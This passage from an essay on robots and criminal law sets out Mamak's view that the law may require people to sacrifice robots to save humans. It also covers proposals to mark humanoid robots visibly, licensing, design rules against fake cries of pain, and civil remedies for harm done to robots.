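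Mamak argues that the law sometimes goes further and *requires* people to sacrifice the robot. The European Convention on Human Rights permits force that kills a human only in a few situations, such as when it is absolutely necessary to defend a person from unlawful violence. Saving an animal or a machine is not one of them. Article 162 of the Polish Criminal Code punishes anyone who fails to help a person in immediate danger of death or serious injury, with up to three years in prison. It excuses him if helping would expose him or another *person* to that kind of danger, but a risk to his property is no excuse. If someone is on fire and a witness could smother the flames with his expensive coat, he has to use it. By the same reasoning, he has to wreck the robot. (English law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers, so a passer-by there could usually walk on without committing a crime.)

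Mamak worries that people may hesitate to sacrifice a robot to save humans. He cites an experiment in which participants had to decide whether to sacrifice a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot to save a group of people. Participants were less willing to sacrifice a robot when they attributed feelings to it. In Poland, someone who failed to save people in a real emergency because he was reluctant to sacrifice a robot could be committing a crime. He would not be committing one if he mistook the robot for a human, because he would lack the necessary intent, but the people would still not be saved.

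Mamak therefore recommends that humanoid robots be easy to tell from humans at a glance, for instance by a light or an object sticking out of the head, and that they send a signal telling other machines, such as driverless cars, what they are. He would let lawmakers require the visible marking only where people might be in danger, such as on streets, and sees no need for it on sex robots that stay indoors. Bryson went further and wanted to keep robots from looking deceptively human, but Mamak thinks the urge to build human-like machines is too strong for a general ban, and that many of them will be useful.

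These rules would help a driver who has half a second to choose between hitting a robot and hitting a pedestrian, but they would do less for people who hesitate out of pity for something they know is a robot. Mamak proposes telling the public that robots must be sacrificed however cute they are. Stopping robots from begging during a rescue might work better. His proposed ban on public violence against life-like robots could also add to the hesitation, since a bystander might remember that hitting them is illegal. The ban should therefore include an explicit exception for saving people.

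Mamak says that preferring humans could be discrimination if robots had the same morally important qualities. The last row of the table might then change. English courts generally don't accept necessity as a defence to murder, so if homicide law protected robots too, the passer-by might have no right to destroy one even to save the child. A recent backup of the robot might help him, because destroying the robot could then count as an injury rather than a killing.

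### Alternatives to punishment

Even a well-drafted offence might be unnecessary, since criminal law is supposed to be a last resort. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, Hörnle warns against relying on it too much to control new technologies. When self-learning robots cause accidents, she prefers strict licensing and compensation without proof of negligence to punishing people just for developing and marketing such robots. She is discussing how to protect people from robots, though, and she accepts that criminal law is "a logical choice" when the aim is to suppress conduct rather than regulate it. Beating a robot for fun seems to be conduct the law should suppress, at least if the robot can suffer, whereas regulation is better suited to how a company tests and scraps thousands of robots.

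Licensing could prevent harm. A regulator could refuse to let a company sell a robot with signs of sentience until the company had shown how it would limit the robot's suffering. The regulator would deal with a few dozen manufacturers instead of millions of owners, but the manufacturer's licence would not stop a buyer from treating the robot cruelly.

Design rules like those Mamak proposes require few resources and no proof of what a robot feels. A rule against fake cries of pain would also remove much of what upsets witnesses, which would weaken the case for banning public violence against robots. But if regulators mistook real cries for fake ones, the rule would silence robots that were suffering.

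Civil remedies work well for owners, who can sue a stranger for the price of the robot. They don't help a robot whose owner beats it, because the owner won't sue himself. A court could appoint a guardian to sue for the robot, but damages would be of little use to something that can't own money. The guardian would do better to ask the court to move the robot to another home.

The 2006 Act also lets an inspector serve an improvement notice on an owner who isn't meeting an animal's needs. The notice sets out what he must do and by when, and he can't be prosecuted for that failure if he complies in time. A similar notice would suit an owner who doesn't realise that his robot's new software has put it on the list, but it would be useless against a stranger who attacks a robot in the street and then disappears.
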